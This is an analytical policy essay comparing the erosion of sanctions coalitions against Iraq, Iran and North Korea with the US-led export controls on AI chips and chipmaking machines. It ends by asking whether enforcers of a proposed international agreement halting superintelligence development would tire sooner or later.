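ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and cost $150–400 million each. If the Dutch government stops ASML from selling one to China, China cannot buy it from another supplier, whereas it could do so with oil. The coalition can therefore be small, but it cannot easily replace a member that leaves. After the US issued its first rules, a US official told Reuters that the rules would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

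### How the coalition formed

The US rules of 7 October 2022 barred sales of high-end AI chips to anyone in China and restricted American help for the country's advanced chip factories. They defined a high-end chip by its performance, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers chips just below the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, found these nearly as good as the barred chips for training AI models and restricted them in October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800 chips, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until the 2023 restrictions.

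In January 2023 Japan and the Netherlands reached an informal understanding with the United States on exports of chipmaking machines, according to a 2026 report by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The three governments have never published its terms. The Netherlands had banned exports of EUV machines to China in 2019. In June 2023 it began to require licences for some less advanced equipment, and Japan announced the same requirement for 23 types of equipment.

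The United States, Japan and the Netherlands acted outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, the existing body for such controls, which keeps a common list of sensitive goods. Adding an item to the list requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take three years. The arrangement's founding document also rules out measures against a particular state. The chip coalition therefore has no organisation behind it, which makes backsliding more likely in Drezner's analysis. Even so, neither Japan nor the Netherlands has abandoned its 2023 controls.

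The Netherlands and Japan have both done less than Washington wanted, at least partly by choice. Analysts disagree about whether they could do more. The two countries' 2023 rules are strong evidence that each can control goods outside the Wassenaar list on its own, although CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* maintains that neither can. The Netherlands relied on an EU provision that allows national controls for public security, and Japan on a 1949 trade law. Both have weaker powers than the United States against individual companies. EU countries have no equivalent of the American Entity List, which requires a licence for exports to named firms, and Japan's list covers only firms linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

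### Older machines and repairs

The largest disagreement is over deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of a longer wavelength than EUV. A factory can still make fine circuits with immersion DUV machines, the most advanced type, by exposing the same layer two to four times. In 2022 SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, sold 7-nanometre-class chips made without EUV machines. The method is expensive, and AEI reports that SMIC's next process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent and that as few as one chip in five may work.

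The Netherlands did not extend its controls to more immersion machines or to measurement and inspection tools until September 2024. Chinese firms used the two years after the first American rules to stockpile. In 2024 they bought roughly 90 immersion machines from ASML, about 70 percent of those it sold.

AEI estimates that those 90 machines could process several million 7-nanometre wafers a year. That is probably too high unless other machines print many of the simpler layers. Each machine can make at most 2.4 million exposures a year, or 216 million for all 90. A 7-nanometre wafer needs more than 80 printing steps, and repeating the dozen most critical layers brings the total to roughly 92 to 116 exposures. Running nonstop, the 90 machines could finish about two million wafers a year.

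Even two million wafers would be far more than Huawei needs for the 1.6 million processor dies it hopes to make in 2026, since each wafer holds dozens of dies. Yet by the same report's figures, China has only 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the American-led chip industry. Low yields and shortages of memory and packaging are probably holding China back at least as much as a lack of machines. New limits on machine sales would therefore come late. Limits on repairs could matter more, because the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML engineers often provide it in China.

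### American law and Dutch machines

Washington can also try to control foreign goods directly. Under its foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad needs an American licence if it was made with US technology or software. The rule works much like secondary sanctions, but it relies on foreign firms' need for American technology rather than for dollars. In December 2024 BIS extended it to foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin chip. CSIS concludes that effectively every chip in the world fits that description, because a chip made with American machines counts as American.

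The 2024 rule exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. The exemption was an inducement to cooperate. Washington gave up nothing by granting it and could withdraw it later. AEI recommends withdrawing it only if diplomacy fails, and notes that ASML depends on light sources from Cymer, a California company.

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would give allies a fixed period to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools, after which the United States would impose the limits itself. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, responded in May 2026 that "every country is responsible for its own laws", according to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*. Soon afterwards he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, a non-binding American initiative to reduce the AI industry's reliance on China. He still objected to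 restrictions on servicing machines that ASML had already delivered.

The Dutch are also cautious because China can retaliate, which Iraq and North Korea could hardly threaten to do. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its lists. CSIS says pressure from this rule was part of why the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico. Retaliation increases *G* in the condition for staying in a coalition, because a government that leaves escapes the punishment as well as regaining its sales.

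South Korea's problem is different because Samsung and SK Hynix run factories in China. The two companies have received one-year waivers to keep importing foreign DUV machines, so going along with the controls costs South Korea less.

### Lost sales and lobbying

ASML sold nearly $12 billion of equipment and services to China in 2024, more than a third of its revenue. China's share fell to 27 percent in 2025, and ASML has told investors to expect about 20 percent in 2026. The controls explain only part of the decline, because the end of the stockpiling and the growth in AI orders from other countries would also have reduced the share.

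Nvidia's losses came more suddenly. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits on sales to China. The company wrote off $4.5 billion and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Nvidia was telling investors not to expect any Chinese revenue, although less advanced chips had earned it $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter.

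Influencing the rules costs much less than this. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop an earlier export bill, the Gain AI Act, from the annual defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the act, says Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against it. If that figure from an opponent is right, Nvidia spent about what it was earning every five hours from its less advanced chips in China.

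### Loosening and tightening together

Lobbying was only part of the reason the United States, the primary sender, relaxed its own controls. In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration again allowed H20 sales, and Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, with 25 percent going to the government. The same day, federal prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network accused of smuggling chips, including H200s, to China.

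A January 2026 rule implemented the announcement. BIS used to presume it would refuse licences for chips of this class, but now reviews each application individually. Conditions include independent testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

| Date | Tighter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on high-end AI chips | |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to slightly slower chips | |
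| December 2024 | 140 more companies listed; limits on fast memory | |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | |
| April–May 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July–August 2025 | | H20 sales allowed again, for a share of revenue |
| September 2025 | Restrictions on companies half owned by listed firms | (BIS later delayed this rule) |
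| December 2025–January 2026 | | H200 sales allowed case by case |
| November 2026 | Limits on rented computing; licences for five more countries | AI Diffusion Rule formally cancelled |

The administration argues that selling American AI technology abroad preserves market share and gives Washington leverage over the countries that depend on it. It also wanted to keep economic relations with China calm before Trump met President Xi Jinping in May 2026. CSIS supports a version of the first argument, warning that every cut in exports leaves the United States with less to withhold later and encourages China to build its own industry. In December 2025 China began requiring its chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers.

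Critics answer that the chips strengthen a military rival. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Nvidia of putting profits before national security and asked why the government had allowed it (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

The lithography figures partly support the critics' case. Seven years after the Dutch ban on EUV exports, China's own production of lithography machines still meets only about 1 percent of its needs, so denial has not quickly produced a Chinese substitute. But dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage only if it is prepared to cut off the supply, and every interruption gives Chinese buyers another reason to switch.

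### Smuggled chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China illegally. At the December hearing, he admitted that smugglers were moving computers containing them (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He still maintained that Nvidia itself had followed the export rules (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

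Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that American officials are investigating. Huang said he learned of the investigation in 2024. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its sites, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Court cases cover only the smuggling that was caught. In the case prosecutors announced in December 2025, the network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty.

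Chips are much easier to hide than oil. A tanker cargo of two million barrels is worth $140 million at $70 a barrel. A server with eight H200s costs roughly $300,000, so the same money buys about 470 servers, which would fit in one large cargo plane. A naval blockade like the one that stopped Iran's tankers would do little to stop chip smuggling, so the controls depend on sellers and customs officers finding out where each server ends up.

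### Rented chips and the rule of 19 November 2026

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them, by renting servers in a country such as Malaysia, sending its data over the internet and downloading the finished model. Until November 2026 the controls dealt mainly with where chips were shipped, and many companies treated such rentals as lawful. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the government's position on the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

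The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, a small cluster by the standards of leading AI companies. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings.

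Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, and so are recommendation systems used by shops and social media. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licensing rules, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing limits through third countries, and repeated that it wants the world to adopt American technology.

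The five countries resemble the frontline states of earlier campaigns, because their data centres lose Chinese customers. The exemption may add to the loss by giving American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to reports that Asian data centres were already looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The hourly rent for one of Nvidia's newest chips had fallen 7 percent since the end of October, to $7.19. The drop would fit a loss of Chinese customers, though many other things affect the price.

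People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Another developer, Z.AI, may have to postpone its next flagship model until at least early 2027. These are forecasts from unnamed sources, and Z.AI was already late, partly because American companies had become better at stopping others from training on their models' answers. Still, the forecasts suggest that rented American chips had been an important way around the controls.

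### The defence bill in December 2026

Congress is moving further than the administration on chip controls. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed stronger restrictions on chip sales to China for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, citing Bloomberg, writes that Scott was the last leader who needed to approve attaching three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The final text had not appeared by 4 December, so the provisions could still change.

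The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would leave the H200 under case-by-case review but give Congress 30 days to block a licence, and it also covers remote access. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their rules. In a real concession to the Netherlands, negotiators have softened its ban on servicing so that ASML could still repair restricted machines in China, but only with American permission.

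The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some way to show whether they have been diverted, such as location checks or regular inventories. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, who has no legal training, examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and allowed "periodic" inspections, which could be announced in advance. An owner who knows the date of an inspection can borrow or move servers beforehand. Nvidia has meanwhile announced that it will require some cloud customers outside the United States to install software that can track its processors.

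### Fatigue, bargaining or a change of policy?

Enforcement fatigue probably doesn't explain the American relaxations. Fatigue should weaken controls fairly steadily, whatever China did, and a government losing the will to enforce them would be unlikely to close the route through rented computing, at some cost to its own chipmakers, or threaten countries that tolerate evasion. A little of the evidence does fit fatigue. CSIS reports that many experienced staff have left BIS and that the bureau has cut its contacts with foreign governments. The November rule came from the Treasury and the National Security Council instead of the bureau's own experts, which may be another sign of the bureau's weakness.

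Bargaining explains the delay to the rule on half-owned companies, which Washington put off during a trade truce with China, better than it explains the H200 decision. That decision looks more like a change of policy. The administration gave a general reason for it, wrote it into a regulation and left it in place when tightening other controls in November. The administration apparently aims to sell China older chips while withholding the newest, whereas the Biden administration tried to withhold both. The payments to the Treasury suggest that money also mattered.

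Dutch resistance is not backsliding either, because the Netherlands never promised to stop servicing older machines. It joined a limited arrangement, and the United States later asked for more. The Netherlands waited until September 2024 to widen its controls, perhaps because it was reluctant to lose sales, but it did not loosen the existing ones.

Licence records would help show which explanation fits the American case. Approvals clustered around summits, followed by refusals when talks went badly, would suggest bargaining. Under a settled policy, the permitted chip would stay about one generation behind the best as new chips arrived. If that gap shrank after each round of lobbying while China offered nothing in return, fatigue or commercial pressure would be the better explanation.

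An early test comes on 17 February 2027, when the 90-day period for existing data centres to obtain licences ends. The government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 without enforcing it.

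## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The campaigns against Iraq, Iran and North Korea and the controls on AI chips differ in their legal basis, their members and the goods they restrict. In the table, peak cooperation is the last time members broadly agreed to tighten or maintain the measures. The first open break is the first time a member publicly relaxed the measures or split from its partners over them. Both dates are matters of judgement.

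| | Iraq | Iran | North Korea | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years from peak cooperation to first open break | 3–4 (1991 to January 1995) | About 3 (July 2015 to May 2018) | About 4½ (December 2017 to May 2022) | About 1 (December 2024 to December 2025) |
| Who broke first | France, a secondary sender | The United States, the primary sender | China and Russia, secondary senders | The United States, the primary sender |
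| What the target could sell or buy | Sold oil and offered future oil fields | Sold cheap oil, later also drones | Sold little of value until 2023, then shells and missiles | Buys chips and chipmaking machines worth billions of dollars a year |
| Humanitarian cost | Severe hunger in the mid-1990s; the reported doubling of child deaths was false | Scarcer and more expensive medicine | Probably serious, but hard to separate from the border closure of 2020 | None known |
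| Change of alliance | None | Russia became a military partner from 2022 | Russia became an ally, by treaty in 2024 | None |
| What replaced the lost cooperation | Air strikes, narrower controls, then invasion | Penalties on foreign firms, snapback, then war and a blockade | Monitoring by 11 states, and national sanctions | Wider reach of American law |
| What the target's programme did meanwhile | No active nuclear, chemical or biological programme in 2003; missile work grew after 1998 | Time to produce uranium for a bomb fell from a year to about a month by early 2022 | Nuclear test in 2017; intercontinental missile tests again from 2022 | Some advanced chips without the best machines, but 1–2 percent of the rival coalition's capacity |

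In the three UN campaigns, the first open break came three to five years after the peak. This is only weak evidence that coalitions have a natural lifespan. The gap for Iraq is six years if the break is dated to the abstentions of October 1997. China had quietly eased its enforcement against North Korea within months of the peak. And in 2018 the United States left a nuclear deal with Iran that was working, rather than a sanctions campaign it had tired of.

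In two of the four cases, Iran and AI chips, the primary sender broke first, while its partners were still keeping to what they had agreed. Drezner describes the reverse order, in which backsliding starts among secondary senders and reaches the primary sender last, when it finds itself alone.

### Commerce, suffering and realignment

The expectation that governments with the most to gain from trade will leave a coalition first fits some cases better than others. It fits Iraq fairly well, because Russia and France had debts to collect and oil fields to develop there. Trade also explains Iran's oil sales, though the buyers were Chinese refiners whose government had never agreed to an oil embargo. Trade is a poor explanation for North Korea before 2022, because the country accounted for about 0.1 percent of China's foreign trade and even less of Russia's, yet both governments stopped supporting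 tighter sanctions.

The chip controls only partly fit the commercial explanation. The United States let Nvidia resume some sales and took a share of the revenue, as that explanation would suggest. But the Dutch government has not loosened its controls, even though ASML earned more than a third of its revenue in China in 2024. The United States can put pressure on ASML through its American suppliers, so the Netherlands would also have a lot to lose by leaving the coalition.

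If civilian suffering drives members away, opposition should spread to governments with no commercial interest in the target, and relief should win some of them back. Opposition to the Iraq sanctions did spread. *How not to sanction* (Drezner 2022) cites an estimate that the price of a month's food for an Iraqi family rose more than 250-fold in the first five years of sanctions. MERIP's *The Politics of Consensus in the Gulf* (2000) argued that a sense of injustice had reduced the Council's agreement on Iraq to a formality, and that Iraq was exploiting "sanctions exhaustion". But relief did not win the critics back, and opposition in the Council kept growing after food began to arrive in 1997.

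Humanitarian suffering explains the weakening of sanctions less well in the other cases. Russia complained about the burden on North Koreans while it was buying North Korean shells, and the United States relaxed the chip controls even though they cause no hunger. Suffering may do more to discourage later sanctions than to weaken existing ones. Drezner thinks the blame for Iraq's hardship made the Security Council less inclined to use economic sanctions elsewhere.

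Russia's behaviour after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 is consistent with realignment between great powers. Newsday (2024) links Russia's reversal on North Korea to its growing hostility towards the West, which made agreement difficult even on matters where the two sides had long agreed. Russia also turned against the sanctions on Iran. The timing alone doesn't show whether the cause was a common shock or gradual fatigue, because the Security Council first sanctioned North Korea and Iran within three months of each other in 2006, so fatigue would have affected both campaigns at about the same time.

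The interrupted sanctions on Iran are a better test of whether fatigue explains the weakening. The Council had lifted most of them in January 2016, so when they returned in September 2025, Russia had not had to enforce them for almost ten years. It still rejected them at once, which fatigue cannot easily explain.

Russia also ended the much newer sanctions on Mali in 2023, although it had its own interests there. Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions* describes a Council divided over sanctions in general, including the arms embargoes on South Sudan and Libya. This too suggests a cause outside the campaigns against Iran and North Korea.

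The coalition on North Korea was weakening before the war in Ukraine. China eased its enforcement in 2018, and *Sanctions Regime on North Korea Weakens Further*, from the Polish research institute PISM, notes that Russia and China were already suggesting relief while the Western permanent members wanted tighter sanctions. That dispute was about how much pressure to apply, but the war apparently led Russia to oppose the monitoring itself. China's position changed less. It abstained when Russia ended the North Korea panel, though it joined the veto of the Iran panel in 2026.

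A slower common cause may also have contributed. Kapoor, in *The limits of sanctions in a multipolar era*, argues that China's rise and new payment and shipping networks give targets more ways around sanctions, and that these networks can weaken the Western system without replacing it. This fits the gradual recovery of Iran's oil exports after 2020 better than it fits Russia's sudden change at the Council.

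Coalitions can also weaken because the primary sender changes its aims, a cause separate from commerce, suffering and realignment. Drezner blames the failures over Iraq and Iran partly on demands that were too large, too numerous and sometimes unstated. After the United States left the nuclear deal, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo made twelve demands of Iran, eight of which had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. In Iraq, American officials wanted regime change, which no Security Council resolution required. A government that joins a coalition to stop a country from getting the bomb has not agreed to pursue these other aims, and it may leave even if it still supports the original one.

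### What fails first

Support for sanctions can weaken separately in votes, monitoring, enforcement and trade. In the campaigns against Iraq and North Korea, it weakened in roughly the same order. Governments first tolerated forbidden trade or enforced the rules less strictly, usually without announcing it. They then disagreed openly in the Security Council, and monitoring ended some years later. The law changed last or not at all, because the reverse veto let any permanent member block the lifting of sanctions.

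North Korea is the clearest example of sanctions weakening while they remain law. China loosened enforcement in the spring of 2018, joined Russia in proposing formal relief in December 2019, and vetoed new sanctions with Russia in May 2022. The panel of experts closed in April 2024, but the trade bans are still law. Iraq's oil trade with Jordan was tolerated from 1990, Council members disagreed openly from 1994, and the inspectors left in December 1998, but the trade embargo remained law until May 2003.

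Iran fits the pattern only loosely, because its oil exports recovered between 2020 and 2025 without breaking any UN ban. The chip coalition never had an independent monitoring body to lose, but smuggling and rented computing were undermining the controls before the United States relaxed them.

Monitoring therefore tends to end after trade has begun to recover. Iraq is a partial exception, because some of its largest illicit flows, including the oil surcharges and the pipeline to Syria, began in 2000, after the weapons inspectors had left. *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 2002 report by the GAO, puts Iraq's illegal oil income for 1997–2001 at $6.6 billion, compared with $51 billion under UN control, or about 11 percent of the total. The inspectors had been looking for weapons, not policing oil sales, so their absence probably did not cause the increase in illicit trade.

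A veto that ends monitoring is a late sign of erosion. It makes sense that the veto comes after trade recovers, because a permanent member has most reason to end monitoring once it or its companies have something to hide. Late discovery of smuggling does not undermine this pattern, since it makes trade appear to recover later than it did.

### An institution that its members can disable

Drezner found that coalitions do better when an international organisation supports them. His data end in 1990, and by then the Security Council had imposed mandatory sanctions on only three countries, so the finding rests mostly on cases involving other organisations and weaker forms of UN support.

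The later record supports Drezner for most UN members. Few North Korean labourers still work outside China and Russia, and Malaysia, for example, recognises UN sanctions but not American ones. Drezner also expected organisations to channel side payments, but the United States organised the main compensation for Iraq's neighbours outside the UN.

Permanent members, by contrast, can disable the institution without leaving it. Russia and China have vetoed panels, blocked committee reports and prevented the appointment of experts while keeping their seats and vetoes. Council meetings, which should reassure each member that the others are committed, now make the split obvious.

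Other countries bear much of the damage. Massoud reported that in August 2026 the ten elected members and five incoming ones complained that the delay in choosing committee chairs was harming the Council's "effectiveness, credibility and institutional integrity". The dispute over Iran was the main cause, but the delay affected committees unrelated to Iran. Drezner ended his article by asking whether coercive measures weaken an institution's other functions, and in this case they did.

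A primary sender can instead choose an organisation in which the target has no powerful allies. The United States acted through NATO when it bombed Serbia in 1999, avoiding a likely defeat in the Security Council. Drezner reports that the coalition held despite domestic pressure in Greece and Italy, and that a Yugoslav official said Belgrade had never expected it to stay united for ten weeks. Because the campaign was so short, it is weak evidence of whether members would give up trade for a decade.

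The chip controls also show that a small coalition can last for a while without an organisation. Japan and the Netherlands have kept their controls since 2023, under American pressure. Drezner's claim that an organisation strengthens a coalition therefore holds only when the members most likely to leave cannot shut down the organisation's work.

### Does erosion mean failure?

The strength of a coalition does not reliably predict how far the target's weapons programme advances. Iraq had no active nuclear, chemical or biological programme in 2003, although the Council had been divided for years. North Korea tested a nuclear device in September 2017, the year China enforced sanctions most strictly, and kept developing missiles after the Council had banned most of its exports. Iran moved much closer to a bomb after 2019, when American penalties had cut its oil exports to their lowest level in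 years.

The targets also started from different positions. North Korea had already tested a nuclear device when the Council first sanctioned it. Iraq ended its nuclear programme in 1991, after losing a war, and intrusive inspections followed.

The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* suggests that the partial erosion of sanctions helped to restrain Saddam Hussein. His main goal was to end the sanctions, and divisions in the coalition gave him hope of relief. Restarting a weapons programme risked undoing the progress he had made. The group thinks this was why Iraq abandoned its biological weapons programme in late 1995, when its economy was at its worst.

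If the sanctions had eroded completely, the outcome would probably have been much worse. The group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended, mainly missiles and battlefield chemical weapons. It also concluded that by 2003 Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. Its account of Saddam's intentions relies heavily on interviews with detained officials who feared prosecution, and it found no written plan.

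Saddam Hussein did not show the same restraint with missiles. The UN allowed Iraq missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres. After the inspectors left in 1998, Iraq bought more foreign parts, including at least 380 rocket engines, and at some point it drew up plans for ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres. None of these longer-range missiles reached production.

Erosion can also contribute to a war even if the sanctions are still keeping weapons out. Drezner says sceptics took attempts to smuggle forbidden goods into Iraq as proof that the embargo was failing, even when officials stopped the goods. By late 2002 the Bush administration had lost faith in the sanctions, partly because other Council members were so eager to trade with Iraq. He argues that the belief that the sanctions had failed led directly to the invasion, and counts them as a catastrophe although they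 had largely achieved their aim. "Directly" may be too strong, since the administration had other reasons for war.

The United States also went to war with Iran in February 2026, five months after the disputed return of UN sanctions. Two weeks into the war, the United States accused Russia and China of protecting Tehran, according to The Express Tribune. The sequence resembles Iraq's but does not show that the split in the Council caused the war. Nobody attacked North Korea, which already had nuclear weapons.

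### Four long cases

These four cases are a biased sample because three of them are campaigns far longer than most sanctions episodes. The table leaves out coalitions that collapsed within months and targets that gave in quickly. It omits South Korea and Libya, for example, which supporters of sanctions cite as nonproliferation successes. The table can therefore show how coalitions weaken in a long campaign, but not how often they weaken. The chip controls are only four years old, so their column could change in a few years.

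The cases are also not independent of one another. The United States was the primary sender in all four, the same five countries held vetoes in the three UN campaigns, and the war in Ukraine affected two of them. Commerce, suffering, realignment and changes in American aims could all have mattered, but there are too few separate cases to measure how much each did.

A long sanctions campaign can also hold, as the one against South Africa did. The white government began making concessions in 1989, but most sanctions stayed in place until it had dismantled apartheid completely. Drezner draws on research that attributes this persistence to the sanctioning countries' being more committed to abolishing apartheid than to striking a bargain with the government.

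## Would AI's value make enforcers tire sooner or later?

No country has signed an AI agreement that provides for sanctions, so any answer must rely on drafts, a few formal models and evidence from other sanctions campaigns. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. MIRI believes that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with current methods.

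### What the drafts provide for

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China that might last for decades. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit many models had already passed by 2025. They would also move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities. An Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, would govern by consensus.

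Members would deny advanced chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement. If a member broke the rules, the Council could demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. Any member could also take "Protective Actions" against a state that was trying to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks and air strikes, but normally only after trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

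The draft agreement does little to keep the enforcers together. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members need not enforce the ban on outsiders and must only "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures". None of the fifteen articles, as MIRI summarises them, compensates a state that loses trade by enforcing. Because the Council needs consensus, the United States and China could each block a call for sanctions against itself. Other members could still act alone and let the Council review their action afterwards, but the burden would then fall on whichever state cares most. Scher and colleagues expect governments to enforce the agreement mainly because they will have understood the danger.

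Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals, including the MIRI draft. They find that the proposals focus more on preventing the misuse of chips already under monitoring than on controlling new chips or finding hidden ones. Seven would register where chips are, three would restrict chip exports and two would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, not the commercial and legal friction that did much to weaken earlier coalitions.

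### Two campaigns against a violator

Enforcers could deny a violator chips and rented computing, or they could cut off its wider trade, including the AI services it sells. MIRI recommends both export controls on chips and import bans on AI services from countries outside the agreement. Denying chips and computing would require a few sellers to give up sales, much as the present chip controls do, while cutting off trade would require many buyers to give up something useful.

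Suppose a violator develops a model that does an engineer's work better and more cheaply than any model the agreement allows. Its customers would lose by complying with the sanctions, as China's independent refineries would have lost by refusing discounted Iranian oil. They might lose more, because a refinery can buy similar oil from Iraq, but nobody else would be selling an equally good model. A navy also cannot blockade a service delivered over the internet. If the violator published the model, foreign companies could run copies on their own computers, leaving no further trade for sanctions to stop.

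The campaigns are connected because serving customers also takes chips. MIRI argues that a country without many advanced chips could not run high-end models at a competitive cost. If chip denial succeeded, the violator would therefore have less to sell.

### Reasons to tire sooner

The potential gains from AI are enormous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars on AI projects and possibly billions more on defeating verification. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo values automating the whole economy at something like $40 trillion a year. That is a guess, and a country that tolerated a violator would get only a small part of it. But even a thousandth would be $40 billion a year, more than three times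 what ASML sold to China in 2024.

Companies would press governments for a share of these gains. MIRI expects firms in member countries to lobby against the agreement if less careful foreign competitors undercut them, and it warns that their reluctance could spread. American farmers and Nvidia have already shown that such pressure can be effective on the country leading the sanctions.

Countries that host data centres would be the new frontline states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that they could misuse their computing power directly or rent it to a party to the agreement. They would lose tenants if they enforced the rules. Jordan was a frontline state because of its location, but a data centre can go almost anywhere with enough electricity, so the list of frontline states would keep changing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a similar shift in chip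 smuggling. After Washington tightened controls on Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia, and new controls there might push it to India or Latin America. Carnegie suggests that officials may eventually "tire of playing whack-a-mole".

Enforcement would also get harder each year if AI research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres larger than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. If a dangerous model needed 10,000 H100s today and the trend continued, it would need about 14 in six years. Inspectors would then be looking for a few servers in an ordinary building. The MIRI draft would ban the research behind the trend to prevent this,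 but a violator would ignore the ban.

A member that suspected others of cheating would also fear falling behind, and that fear could spread without proof. The two leading powers would feel it most. The United States was the first to break with the coalition in two of the four earlier cases, and under the MIRI draft it would be both a main enforcer and one of the two countries with the most to gain by breaking out. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that unpredictable American chip policy already makes planning difficult for partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, and gives governments a reason to build their own AI systems.

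Finally, civilians would go without some benefits. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up useful AI capabilities, although it permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. If a violator's general-purpose model discovered a cancer drug, governments that banned the model's services would have to explain the ban to patients. Campaigners would probably publish estimates of how many people the halt had killed. Like UNICEF's figure for Iraq, these estimates would rely on comparison with a hypothetical world, and they would be even harder to check.

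### Reasons to tire later

Few enforcers are needed to deny a country chips, because few companies control the critical steps of production. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for leading chips infeasible for now. Iran survived American penalties because China kept buying its oil. If China belonged to the coalition, a smaller violator would have no comparable partner to supply it with chips. But a campaign against China itself would look much like the present chip controls, with the same disputes over older machines and repairs.

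An Iranian bomb would threaten Israel far more than it would threaten Japan, but Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger every state, including the enforcers. A government that believed this would put a very high value on success, which is *V* in the condition for staying in a coalition.

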